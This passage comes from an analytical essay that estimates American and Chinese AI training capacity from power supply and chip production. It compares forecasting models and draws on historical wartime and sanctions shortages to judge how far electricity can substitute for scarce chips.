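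PJM is also working on rules that would let a data centre connect sooner if it agrees to use less power when supply is tight. Technology companies strongly opposed an earlier version because it would have let PJM force them to take part if too few volunteered. The dispute was about the terms, but Epoch AI's 76 gigawatts will not be available in practice until companies accept some version of them.

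On-site power can't easily meet all the new demand from data centres. Arshad cites an estimate by Howden, an insurance broker, that data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power, about 110 gigawatts, from off-grid sources by 2030 to keep their share of grid capacity at its 2025 level. Howden itself thinks this unlikely. The figure implies total demand of about 190 gigawatts, nearly twice what Epoch AI assumed for AI. Howden also says power to data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000. That would be a 77-fold increase, which is hard to reconcile with the flat electricity use that Brookings found from 2005 to 2016.

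Forecasts of delay rely less on extrapolation. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that she expects 50 to 60% of projects to miss the one-to-two-year timelines their developers expect. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that Goldman Sachs expects only 50 to 60% of planned capacity to come online, and lists shortages of skilled workers and equipment along with local opposition. These figures fit Epoch AI's estimate of "months" if most late projects are only somewhat late. They are harder to reconcile with that estimate if the other 40 to 50% of planned capacity is never built, although some of that capacity may be duplicates, since developers often propose one project at several sites and build at only one.

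In its essay, Epoch AI said little about voters, who have since become a serious obstacle. On 3 November 2026 they rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, partly because of electricity prices. Arshad reports a study in which Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell estimated that data centres raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas. Across four grids, data centres paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs of their growth, and other customers paid the rest.

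The companies could afford the other $5.13 billion, which is less than 1% of the nearly $700 billion that, according to *The Mirror Scarcity*, the four largest cloud companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026. Paying it might soften the opposition, but some residents also object to the noise, the water use or the buildings themselves, so a wealthy company would find it harder to win a local referendum than to buy a turbine.

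### Whether power or chips are scarcer now

Nvidia's 2026 output would need about 14 gigawatts if every chip drew as much power as a GB200, including its share of the system and cooling. If three-quarters of the chips stay in the United States, American companies would need about 11 gigawatts to run them. Some of that power can come from retiring older, less efficient hardware, so a company short of power can keep adding compute as long as it can buy new chips.

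AI chips have become harder to buy. Live Science describes computing capacity as something a company can get "with enough money", but that leaves out the worldwide memory shortage. If American companies had large stocks of finished chips waiting for electricity, they would have less reason to compete for more, and memory prices should fall. Memory prices are an imperfect test of whether chips are waiting for electricity, because companies order chips long before they know when a data center will be ready.

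The balance between chips and power also differs from company to company. Microsoft could have chips but no buildings ready for them, while a smaller laboratory has a powered site but is still waiting for chips. One could rent its site or chips to the other, and former Bitcoin miners are already leasing their power connections to AI companies. Such deals reduce the number of unused chips, even when no one builds a new power station.

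## How analysts forecast training capacity from power

An analyst who knows how much power a data centre will have can estimate the largest training run it could complete. Most forecasts of this kind use some version of one formula:

training compute = power × FLOP per joule × time × utilisation

A watt is one joule per second, so power times FLOP per joule gives a cluster's peak speed. Time is the length of the run in seconds. For a site short of power, this is the earlier min() formula multiplied by time.

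### One gigawatt for 100 days

Suppose a site has 1 GW for its computing equipment, not counting cooling, and runs it for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 35% utilisation. That utilisation is the middle of the 30 to 40% range that *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) gives for large training runs. Epoch AI prepared the study for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
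|---|---|---|
| All-in efficiency (TFLOP per joule) | 0.54 | 1.24 |
| Peak speed at 1 GW (FLOP/s) | 5.4 × 10^20 | 1.24 × 10^21 |
| AI chips needed | 690,000 | 500,000 |
| Training compute in 100 days (FLOP) | 1.6 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^27 |

Assuming the same utilisation for both systems probably favours Huawei. If Huawei's system ran at 30%, the rate Huawei reached in training its own large model, and Nvidia's ran at 40%, the results would be 1.4 × 10^27 and 4.3 × 10^27 respectively.

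The efficiency figure has to cover the whole system. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the main chips take about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. An analyst who counted only the Ascend 910C's rated power would overestimate how much compute 1 GW can support by a factor of two.

The formula doesn't account for chip supply. The CloudMatrix site needs 690,000 Ascend 910Cs, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 430,000 in 2026. The GB200 site would take less than a tenth of Nvidia's output for the year.

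### Epoch AI's 2024 study

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, the largest training run would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030.

The study started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling, the cluster needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But the researchers expected that by 2030 chips would be four times as efficient, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double efficiency again, and runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times what Llama needed, or roughly 6 GW.

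That result depends heavily on the expected improvements. Six gigawatts of GB200s running for 100 days at 35% utilisation would do only 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP, about a ninth as much.

The researchers then estimated how much power one company could get. They expected American data-centre capacity to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with 30 GW of that for AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and used 80% of its share for one training run, that run would have about 8 GW. They made similar estimates for chips, training data and the delays caused by chips exchanging results.

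| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1 to 5 GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP were likely to be feasible, and that power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips. The estimated ranges for the two overlap so much that this order was uncertain. Epoch AI has since become less worried about power, as its December 2025 essay on the American grid shows.

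### Forecasts from growth rates

EPRI's study works with growth rates instead of a fixed target:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

If training compute grows fourfold in a year while runs become 26% longer and chips become 40% more energy-efficient, power grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3. That is close to the 2.2-fold annual growth researchers measured in the power used for the largest runs.

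The analysts assumed that each year through 2030, compute would grow 4.2-fold, efficiency would rise by 33 to 52%, and run length would increase by 10 to 20%. They sampled randomly from these ranges, allowing for some uncertainty in compute growth too, and found that power would probably grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. If power grew at that rate from a trend value of about 80 MW at the start of 2025, the largest run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

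The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adopts the 4 to 16 GW range. It says planned energy projects can probably support training runs of around 10 GW, so power is unlikely to stop compute from growing before 2030.

RAND, an American research institute, forecast the power needed by all AI data centres rather than by a single training run. According to EPRI, RAND assumed that the supply of AI chips would grow by 70% a year, based on Epoch AI's 2024 study. RAND's *Policy Currents* (2025) puts the total at 68 GW worldwide by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. For a single site, TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* quotes RAND's forecast of up to 1 GW by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030.

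EPRI applied the same 70% growth rate to a starting point of 10 GW and got only 140 GW for 2030. RAND's total seems to be higher because RAND expected capacity to double during 2025 and counted another year of growth. EPRI's other methods, based on spending and on the compute already installed, gave between 60 and 120 GW.

RAND starts with the number of chips and estimates how much electricity they need, so having more electricity doesn't raise the chip count. Applied to Huawei, the same method gives the earlier figure of about 2.2 GW for a year's production.

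In weakest-link models such as Stanford's teaching calculator, the slowest-growing input limits total growth. By default, that input is energy, which grows by 15% a year. If energy grew by 50% a year instead, memory bandwidth would become the limit and total growth would reach only 28%.

The default result is also misleading because the calculator measures chip production in FLOP/s but energy supply in watts. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, 15% annual growth in power can support 61% annual growth in compute. That exceeds the 45% growth in chip production, so energy would no longer be the bottleneck.

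| Model | Inputs | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Power, chips, data, communication delays | Find the lowest limit | 2 × 10^29 FLOP feasible by 2030 |
| EPRI, 2025 | Growth in compute, efficiency and run length | Divide compute growth by the other two | 4 to 16 GW for the largest run in 2030 |
| RAND, 2025 | Growth in chip supply | Convert chips into power | 327 GW for all AI data centres by 2030 |
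| Stanford | Growth in chips, memory, energy and networks | Take the slowest | Compute supply grows 15% a year |

### How efficiency and run length change the results

Small changes in annual growth add up over five years. The table applies EPRI's formula to the same 80 megawatts in early 2025.

| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth | Run-length growth | Power for the largest run in early 2030 |
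|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 times | 40% | 15% | 9.7 GW |
| 4.2 times | 26% | 15% | 16 GW |
| 4.2 times | 52% | 15% | 6.4 GW |
| 4.2 times | 40% | none | 19 GW |
| 4.2 times | 40% | 26% | 6.1 GW |
| 3.6 times | 40% | 15% | 4.5 GW |

The evidence supports a range of estimates for how fast AI chips become more energy-efficient. Efficiency improved by 40% a year across nine widely used AI chips and by 26% a year across a broader set of 47 processors. The gain from the H100 to the B200 was equivalent to 27% a year. EPRI's upper figure of 52% assumes that companies will also switch to 8-bit training and get the full benefit. Physical limits should not stop progress this decade, since even a cautious estimate leaves room for a 50-fold improvement.

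All these figures describe a market led by Nvidia. Huawei's Ascend 910C does only 14% more 16-bit work per joule than the 910B of two years earlier, an improvement of about 7% a year. If that rate and Nvidia's 40% a year both lasted five years, today's 2.3-fold gap in system efficiency would grow to almost nine-fold. Two chips are a weak basis for a trend, and Huawei expects larger gains from shorter number formats. Still, a forecast that applies Nvidia's rate to China would probably overestimate how much compute China's electricity could support.

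With a longer run, a given amount of training needs less power and fewer chips. The 1 GW sites in the first example would do twice as much training in 200 days as in 100 with the same chips. A Chinese laboratory can therefore offset part of a chip shortage by training for longer, but not by buying more electricity.

EPRI cites a study that found no reason to train for more than 14 or 15 months, because a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and finish at the same time with a better model. This argument is weaker for a company whose next chips will be only slightly better, but that company could still benefit from better methods by starting later. By one estimate, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year.

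EPRI's researchers also warn that the terms in their formula affect one another. If companies stop lengthening their runs, they may accept slower growth in compute instead of building larger clusters. If chips become more efficient, companies may train larger models and use just as much power.

### Training across several sites

A company that cannot get enough power at one site may be able to split a training run across several. In Epoch AI's 2024 study, this raised the largest possible run from 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

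Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a 10 GW example with 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million GB200 chips and complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. That is somewhat more computation per gigawatt than in the first example, mainly because this one assumes 8-bit numbers.

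Every site would keep a full copy of the model and process a share of each batch of training data proportional to its computing capacity. The sites would then exchange their proposed changes to the parameters, combine them and start the next batch. Processing each batch would take about 4.8 seconds, and the exchange would take another 0.22 seconds over a dedicated fibre network 4,800 kilometres long, lengthening the run by at most 5%.

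The network would have to carry 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second between neighbouring sites, about 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres.

Companies have already split training across sites on a smaller scale. Google trained its Gemini models across data centres in different metropolitan areas, and Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus while they can find one, because a spread-out network needs more permits and has more points of failure.

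China could use the same method to combine chips from its scattered computing hubs if it built fast enough links between them. Ordinary connections would be too slow. A 10-gigabit line can send the updates for a model of only about 560 million parameters in a second. Joining sites would let one training run use more of China's existing chips, but would not add to the total.

### What companies had built by late 2026

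The forecasts of total power have so far been too low. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. RAND had expected about 21 GW that year, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. Capacity now has to grow by only about 50% a year to reach the 68 GW that RAND forecast for 2027.

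Epoch AI's 2024 study also underestimated the pace of growth. It allowed for about 30 GW of AI power capacity in the United States in 2030, but the country already had about 15 GW at the end of 2025 if, as EPRI assumes, it has half the world's capacity.

Individual sites have grown roughly as EPRI forecast. The record for power at one data centre has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months. This is within EPRI's range of 2.2 to 2.9. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. These rates imply that efficiency improved by about 43% a year, close to the usual assumption of 40%.

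The largest site in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares it with a Huawei site, and the estimated size of that site implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In 100 days at 35% utilisation, Colossus 2 could do about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If the compute used for a training run grows fourfold a year and reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP at the start of 2030, a run at the start of 2027 would require about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, so the hardware for it exists.

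If Colossus 2 used only GB200s, it would draw about 0.9 GW before cooling. EPRI's growth rates imply 0.4 to 0.6 GW for the largest training run in late 2026. However, a company may divide a site between several jobs, so its size does not prove that anyone has done a run that large.

Some projects are behind schedule. OpenAI's site in Abilene had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, a quarter of what its developers had planned for that year. Epoch AI still expects the whole Stargate project, with seven American sites, to exceed 9 GW by 2029.

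The Huawei site in the comparison is in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and other evidence to estimate that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts for computing. That is about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, roughly 14% more than SemiAnalysis's estimate for CloudMatrix implies.

Horinger has only 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, although Inner Mongolia has some of China's cheapest and most plentiful power. In 100 days at 35% utilisation, Horinger could do about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. It would need about 200 days to match the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known in 2025.

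Epoch AI expects the Horinger site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 megawatts by early 2028. The additional chips would use about 3,000 watts per H100-equivalent, more than the chips already there. If that projection is right, the site's efficiency will get worse, while industry forecasts assume steady improvement.

### Why these forecasts are only ceilings for China

Most of these models assume that a company with enough money and power can buy the chips it needs. EPRI extrapolates from past growth in compute, which came mainly from companies with access to Nvidia's best products. Epoch AI's 2024 study included a limit on chips, but it treated production as a world market and assumed that one company could own 10 to 40% of the total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise projects that large companies will keep growing by taking a large share of the available chips.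 Export controls are meant to stop Chinese companies from taking such a share.

The resulting error can be large, as it is for China. Even by the cautious earlier estimate, the country has 55 GW to spare at peak demand, or about 46 GW for computing at a PUE of 1.2. With CloudMatrix systems, the formula gives a training run of 7.4 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. That run would need more than 31 million Ascend 910Cs, about 20 times Huawei's 2026 production of all Ascend chips.

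If China put its entire 2026 production of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents into one training run, the run would reach 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is less than a twentieth of the power-based figure and slightly less than 1 GW of GB200s could do.

More spare power would widen the error, because it would raise the ceiling without adding to the 1.1 million. Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that by 2030 China will have spare power capacity equal to more than three times the world's data-centre demand.

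Forecasts that state the number of chips as well as the power make it easier to see why electricity alone may not be enough. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* estimates that American AI expansion by 2030 will take 80 to 160 million H100-equivalents and 40 to 90 GW. China may be able to supply that much electricity, but at its 2026 rate of chip production it would need more than 70 years to make even 80 million H100-equivalents.

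The ceiling could become a reasonable forecast if Chinese chip production grows enough. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, which would need 30 to 45 GW at current efficiency. Those chips could do 3.6 to 5.4 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, fairly close to what the formula gives for 46 GW. An analyst could then infer much more about China's training capacity from its power supply than in 2026.

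### What a two-country model would need

A model comparing American and Chinese training capacity would have to track chips and power separately in each country. For each type of chip, it would need to include how many there are, how fast they run, how much power they draw and when their owners retire them. China's total would include chips made domestically, imported under licence or smuggled in. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would count towards those companies' compute but use another country's electricity.

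For power, the model would need the date each site is connected. It would then take the smaller of the two limits at each site and add up the results. To estimate the size of a training run from that total, it would also need utilisation, the length of the run and the share of the country's compute that one project can use.

No published model appears to make the full forecast from power to training capacity for both the United States and China, but several cover parts of it. McGuire compares chip production and estimates that Huawei's output, measured in computing power, will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, 2026) examines the performance gap that export rules could create between the chips China may buy and those it may not.

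*AI Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a national model that multiplies a country's total compute by the fraction used for training, recently almost 70%. The model then accounts for the compute and hours that a leading AI model requires. The paper calls its findings "extremely preliminary", so they are more useful as a list of variables than as a forecast.

The AI Futures Project also considers how concentrated each country's compute is. In its scenario, China has 15% of the world's AI compute and puts two-thirds of that, or 10% of the world total, into one national project. The leading American project has 15 to 20% of the world total, only 1.5 to 2 times as much. The scenario may now overstate China's share, since Chinese companies are making less than 5% as much compute as Nvidia is adding in 2026.

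This rough calculation uses figures given earlier and counts only new chips from 2026. It assumes that China concentrates two-thirds of its new chips in one run. For the United States, it uses the 26% share from Epoch AI's 2024 study (a third of the compute, with 80% of that for training). It also assumes that every run lasts 100 days at 35% utilisation.

| | China | United States, all chips powered | United States, half powered |
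|---|---|---|---|
| New compute in use (million H100-equivalents) | 1.1 | 17 | 8.5 |
| Share in the largest run | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Largest run (FLOP) | 2.2 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 6.6 × 10^27 |

China's new chips need about 2.6 GW, which it already has, so more electricity would not give it more compute. Concentrating its chips in one training run would reduce the American lead from 15 times in total compute to 6 times in the largest run. A severe American power shortage would halve that lead. The two countries' largest runs would be equal only if the United States left about five-sixths of its new chips without power or China obtained six times as many chips.

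In a discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one commenter objected that the compute forecast behind the AI Futures Project's scenario had almost ignored Chinese chip production. Another expected China to remain well behind in 2027 but saw a serious chance that it would overtake the United States after 2030, when China might have its own EUV machines and American companies might face worse power shortages.

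## What blockades and shortages show about replacing a missing input

Forecasts of China's training capacity treat its supply of chips as a fixed limit. Experts made similar forecasts about food, fuel and metals in earlier conflicts, and many were wrong because people found ways to manage with less. Economists and historians have since studied how people managed and why some failed.

### How Britain avoided famine

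In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), the American economist Mancur Olson asked how Britain, the country most dependent on trade, had survived the Napoleonic Wars and two world wars without famine. German leaders considered food essential and expected a country without enough of it to give in. Olson argued that a blockade rarely takes away all of a good, and that people who lose part of their food first give up its least important uses, such as brewing beer or fattening animals. Rich countries have more of these uses to give up. The economic historian Mark Harrison explains in a VoxEU column that Olson thought "the type of use" makes something a necessity, rather than the type of good.

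*Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1* (Broadberry and Vonyó, 2025) draws on Olson to explain the war's outcome. Before the war, Britain produced only 35% of the calories it needed, while Germany produced 80%. The German navy believed that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would starve Britain out within six months. In April 1917, worldwide shipping losses reached 881,000 tons.

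By September convoys had helped bring losses below 300,000 tons a month. Britain also got more out of its remaining ships. It bought a larger share of its imports from North America, which shortened the average voyage, and used special battalions of workers to unload ships faster. It imported 7 million tons less in 1917 than in 1916, and saved shipping space for food by putting off construction that needed bulky timber and iron. Farmers ploughed up pasture to grow grain and potatoes, which supply more calories per acre than meat and milk. Average consumption stayed above 3,300 calories a day, the estimated need of an adult man. In the Second World War, Britain's food imports had halved by 1942, but calorie consumption per person barely changed.

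Germany did much worse in the first war, although it depended less on imports. Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare*, estimates that its food supply fell by 44% between 1913 and 1917. Lost imports account for only about 27% of that fall. The rest was lower output from German farms, which had lost men, horses and fertiliser to the war effort. Broadberry and Vonyó add that government mistakes made the shortage worse. Price caps on some foods led farmers to produce others instead, and officials had 9 million pigs killed to save grain without realising that the pigs also supplied manure.

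### Ball bearings and fuel

German tanks and aircraft needed ball bearings, which let shafts and wheels turn with little friction. About half of Germany's supply came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt. American planners assumed that losing these plants would cripple arms production, much as it would under a Leontief production function.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), an official team that inspected German factories and records, reports that 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943 and that by September its output was down to 35% of the earlier level. A second raid in October again caused severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers and did not return for four months.

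During the pause, the Germans drew on large stocks and redesigned equipment to use other types of bearings. They moved production to scattered sites and repaired the old plants, where the bombs had damaged the buildings far more than the machines. Output was back to its earlier level by autumn 1944. The survey found no evidence that the raids had "any measurable effect on essential war production". Olson pointed out that many machines had never needed ball bearings, because simpler plain bearings worked just as well.

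Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, took the threat more seriously. *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022) reproduces a 1945 interrogation in which he named ball bearings among the targets that could have been decisive. His view is compatible with the survey's finding, since the Allies dropped only about 0.5% of their bombs on the bearing industry and gave it four months to recover.

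The Allies did not make the same mistake with fuel. Germany had little oil of its own and made most of its aviation fuel from coal in a small number of chemical plants. Bombers began attacking these plants in May 1944 and returned whenever one restarted. According to the Strategic Bombing Survey, the plants' monthly output fell from 316,000 tons to 17,000 by September. Workers repeatedly reopened the largest plant, Leuna, but 22 attacks kept its average output to 9% of capacity. Germany assigned as many as 350,000 people to repairs and new construction, but such large and complex plants were hard to divide among smaller sites.

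Germany's fuel stocks ran out in about six months. By then it had plenty of equipment it could not use. Its factories delivered a record 3,375 fighters in September 1944, some of which probably stayed on the ground for lack of fuel or pilots. Early in 1945, Soviet forces overran 1,200 German tanks that had no petrol.

Investigators disagreed about what finally caused the collapse. Harrison reports that a British survey gave more weight to the bombing of the railways, which stopped materials and remaining stocks from reaching the factories. Freight fell in the 23 railway districts that bombers attacked but not in the other eight, and arms production fell one or two months later. Harrison warns that the link between freight and arms production rests on only ten months of data, from a time when everything was collapsing at once.

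### Machines for Indian cotton

Before the American Civil War, Britain's mills got most of their cotton from the southern United States. The war cut off much of that supply from 1861, and the mills turned to Indian cotton, which had shorter fibres and was harder to clean. Many workers in Lancashire, the centre of the industry, lost their jobs or had their hours cut.

Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, found that inventors responded by developing machines better suited to Indian cotton. As these machines became available, mills could do more with Indian cotton, so its price relative to American cotton recovered even though it had become relatively more plentiful.

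According to the theory behind this result, which input inventors try to improve depends on whether the inputs can replace each other. American and Indian cotton were close substitutes, so mills could switch to the more plentiful kind, which gave inventors a larger market for machines that used it. When two inputs have to work together, inventors gain more by finding ways to use less of the scarce one, as happened with fuel in the American economy after 1973.

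Chips and electricity work together, so the theory predicts that Chinese engineers will try to get more computing from each chip. Better software and shorter number formats fit that prediction. Huawei's Ascend chip is the closest match to Indian cotton because it is a weaker version of the missing input. Huawei has made large gains by improving the software for Ascend, and the shortage of Nvidia chips gives Chinese laboratories a reason to continue that work.

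### Germany without Russian gas

Germany was getting 55% of its gas from Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The next month, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (*What if?*, 2022) forecast that ending all Russian energy imports would lower Germany's GDP by 0.5 to 3% in the short run. They advised that any embargo should begin as soon as possible, so that firms and households could adapt over the summer, and that the government should commit to high gas prices.

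Other forecasts were much gloomier. *Economic consequences of a sudden stop of energy imports* put the loss from a gas embargo at 3.2 to 8%, or 1.2 to 3% if Germany could easily find other suppliers. Some studies funded by trade unions or business groups predicted a loss of 12%. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was "irresponsible" to rely on mathematical models that did not really work.

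Russia began cutting supplies sharply in June and shut the main pipeline at the end of August. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, compared the forecasts with what followed. Two of the three had worked on the optimistic forecast, so they were partly judging their own work. The German economy grew by almost 2% in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Other events also affected growth, but if the cutoff had reduced output by 12%, Germany would have had an implausible boom without it.

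Germany bought gas from other countries, including American gas that arrived through Dutch ports. From July 2022 to March 2023, it also used about 20% less gas than in previous years, with industry cutting its use by 26% and households by 17%. Output of chemicals, glass and other energy-intensive goods fell by up to 20%, but the rest of industry was hardly affected, partly because companies could import those goods. Gas stores were still about 65% full at the end of the winter. Moll and colleagues calculate that the stores would have been about 25% full if Russian supply had stopped in March 2022, so Germany could probably have managed without the Russian gas it received after that.

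The economist Tarek Hassan agrees that the forecast proved right but stresses in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (2023) that good policy was essential, because such forecasts assume governments leave price signals and incentives in place. Germany's price caps on food in the First World War show what can happen when they do not.

Moll and colleagues also show how much a little flexibility can help. If gas and other inputs worked only in fixed proportions, 20% less gas would mean 20% less output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.05, the same cut would reduce output by only 2.7%. Their result implies that gas makes up about 1% of total costs, whereas chips make up about 90% of the combined cost of chips and power in a data centre. The table applies the same formula to both cases.

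| Elasticity | Output lost with 20% less gas | Computing lost with 20% fewer chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 19.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 18.4% |

A limited ability to substitute other inputs makes up for most of a gas shortage but hardly helps with a chip shortage. Even at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited electricity would reduce the loss of computing only from 18.4% to about 11%. China's economy as a whole could probably cope with a chip shortage as well as Germany's coped without Russian gas. But the export controls target AI, and an AI laboratory without chips is more like a German chemical plant without gas than like the German economy as a whole.

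### The rare-earth scare of 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets, catalysts and electronics. In 2010 China restricted exports of them during a dispute with Japan. The Strauss Center's *In CFR Report, Gholz Examines Case of China, Rare Earth Elements* (2014) notes that China had come to produce 97% of the world's supply.

Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, therefore treat the episode as close to a best case for a country trying to hurt others by withholding an input. Yet they found that buyers and sellers adjusted in ways that kept the cost to the target low. They argue that market structure strongly affects whether sanctions work, and that estimates of the damage are wrong if they ignore how the market will respond.

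Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think*, a commentary that favours free markets, describes how a shortage of rare earths eased before new mines could fully open. China could not police its thousands of small miners, and rare earths left the country through its neighbours. Oil refineries temporarily used other catalysts, and magnet makers changed their alloys to need less of the metals. Prices had soared in 2011 but soon returned to their earlier level.

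The restrictions may also have harmed China's interests. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* found that the restrictions led industries abroad to develop new technology, possibly enough to leave those industries better off. Critics of the chip controls make a similar argument about Huawei and CXMT.

After China restricted rare earths again in April 2025, Human Progress cited the 2010 restrictions as evidence that markets can quickly weaken such pressure. But carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week in May. Foreign companies had adapted well enough to get through the first shortage, but 15 years later they still depended on China.

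### What made replacement possible

| Case | What replaced the input | Usable substitute at the start? | Did the pressure continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British food, 1917–18 | Nearer suppliers, less waste, more home-grown crops | Yes | Yes, but convoys weakened it |
| German ball bearings, 1943–44 | Stocks, plain bearings, scattered plants | Yes | No, it stopped for four months |
| German fuel, 1944–45 | Stocks | Very little | Yes |
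| British cotton, 1860s | Indian cotton, then new machines | Yes, but of lower quality | Yes, until the war ended |
| German gas, 2022–23 | Other suppliers, lower use, stored gas | Yes | Yes |
| Rare earths, 2010–11 | Smuggling, other catalysts, leaner alloys | For some uses | Only weakly |

Germany ran out of fuel because its stocks did not last long enough for it to find a replacement. China has likewise relied on a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory, now dwindling, while it looks for a replacement. The United States helped China build that stockpile by leaving Samsung time to ship more memory before the controls took full effect, and the later reversals over Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips also weakened the pressure on China.

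It also helped if a country could give up less important uses of the missing input. Harrison reports that bombing reduced total output in heavily bombed German towns by 13.7% but reduced their war production by only 6%, because Germany shifted much of the damage to civilian industry. China could similarly move chips from advertising or video recommendations to training its best models. This would narrow the American lead in the largest training runs, which extra electricity would not do.

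A substitute that already exists is much easier to use than one that engineers still have to invent. Huawei covered part of its memory shortage by using slower memory where speed mattered less, much as German engineers used plain bearings where those were good enough. SMIC had older machines that could do some of the work of EUV machines, though less well. China will take much longer to develop its own EUV machines.

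### How well the comparison fits AI chips

Forecasters have already underestimated China once in the way these cases would suggest. Huawei's output in 2026 is much higher than SemiAnalysis expected a year earlier, because the company found ways around its shortage of Chinese HBM.

China also fits Olson's own conditions for withstanding economic warfare fairly well. According to VoxEU, Olson thought economic warfare could sometimes work. He thought it failed mainly when the target was rich enough to have many unimportant uses for a good and still had enough for the important ones. China is much richer than wartime Germany, and it still makes, imports and rents large numbers of chips.

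But Huawei's replacements were other kinds of memory and other sources of supply. More electricity did not produce any of those extra chips, just as more tanks did not give Germany more fuel. The best historical support for using a plentiful input to stretch a scarce one comes from Britain's ports, where the number of battalion workers unloading ships rose from 2,131 in January 1917 to 5,760 in July. They could not replace sunken ships, but they shortened the time the remaining ships spent in port. Similarly, Huawei uses electricity to run fast optical links so that its chips spend less time waiting for one another. The gain is limited in both cases. Raising utilisation from 30% to 40% would add a third to Huawei's useful computing, while Nvidia's output in 2026 is 26 times Huawei's.

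Chips also improve much faster than the goods in these cases. A ball bearing from 1943 was still useful in 1944, and gas from the United States burns as well as gas from Russia, so Germany only had to restore its old level of supply. The compute used for the largest AI training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, if China took two years to match today's largest run, the leaders' largest run would by then use about 16 times as much compute.

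China may not need to match the United States in AI. Under blockade, Britain needed enough calories to keep its people healthy, whether or not Americans ate better. Similarly, the record of past shortages is encouraging if China mainly wants useful AI services, since improving algorithms can let even a fixed stock of chips support more capable models over time. Training the world's most capable model would be harder, because China would have to keep up with a rival whose chips are also improving.

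Adaptation can also end when the shortage does. Britain promised its farmers minimum grain prices in 1917, but prices collapsed after the war and the government withdrew the promise in 1921. When the Second World War began, Britain was again heavily dependent on imported food. Chinese companies might likewise return to Nvidia if they could buy its chips freely. Huawei would then have fewer customers, and developers would have less reason to improve its software. That may be one reason Beijing is holding back imports of the H200.

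## Cases in which energy or industrial effort stood in for better technology

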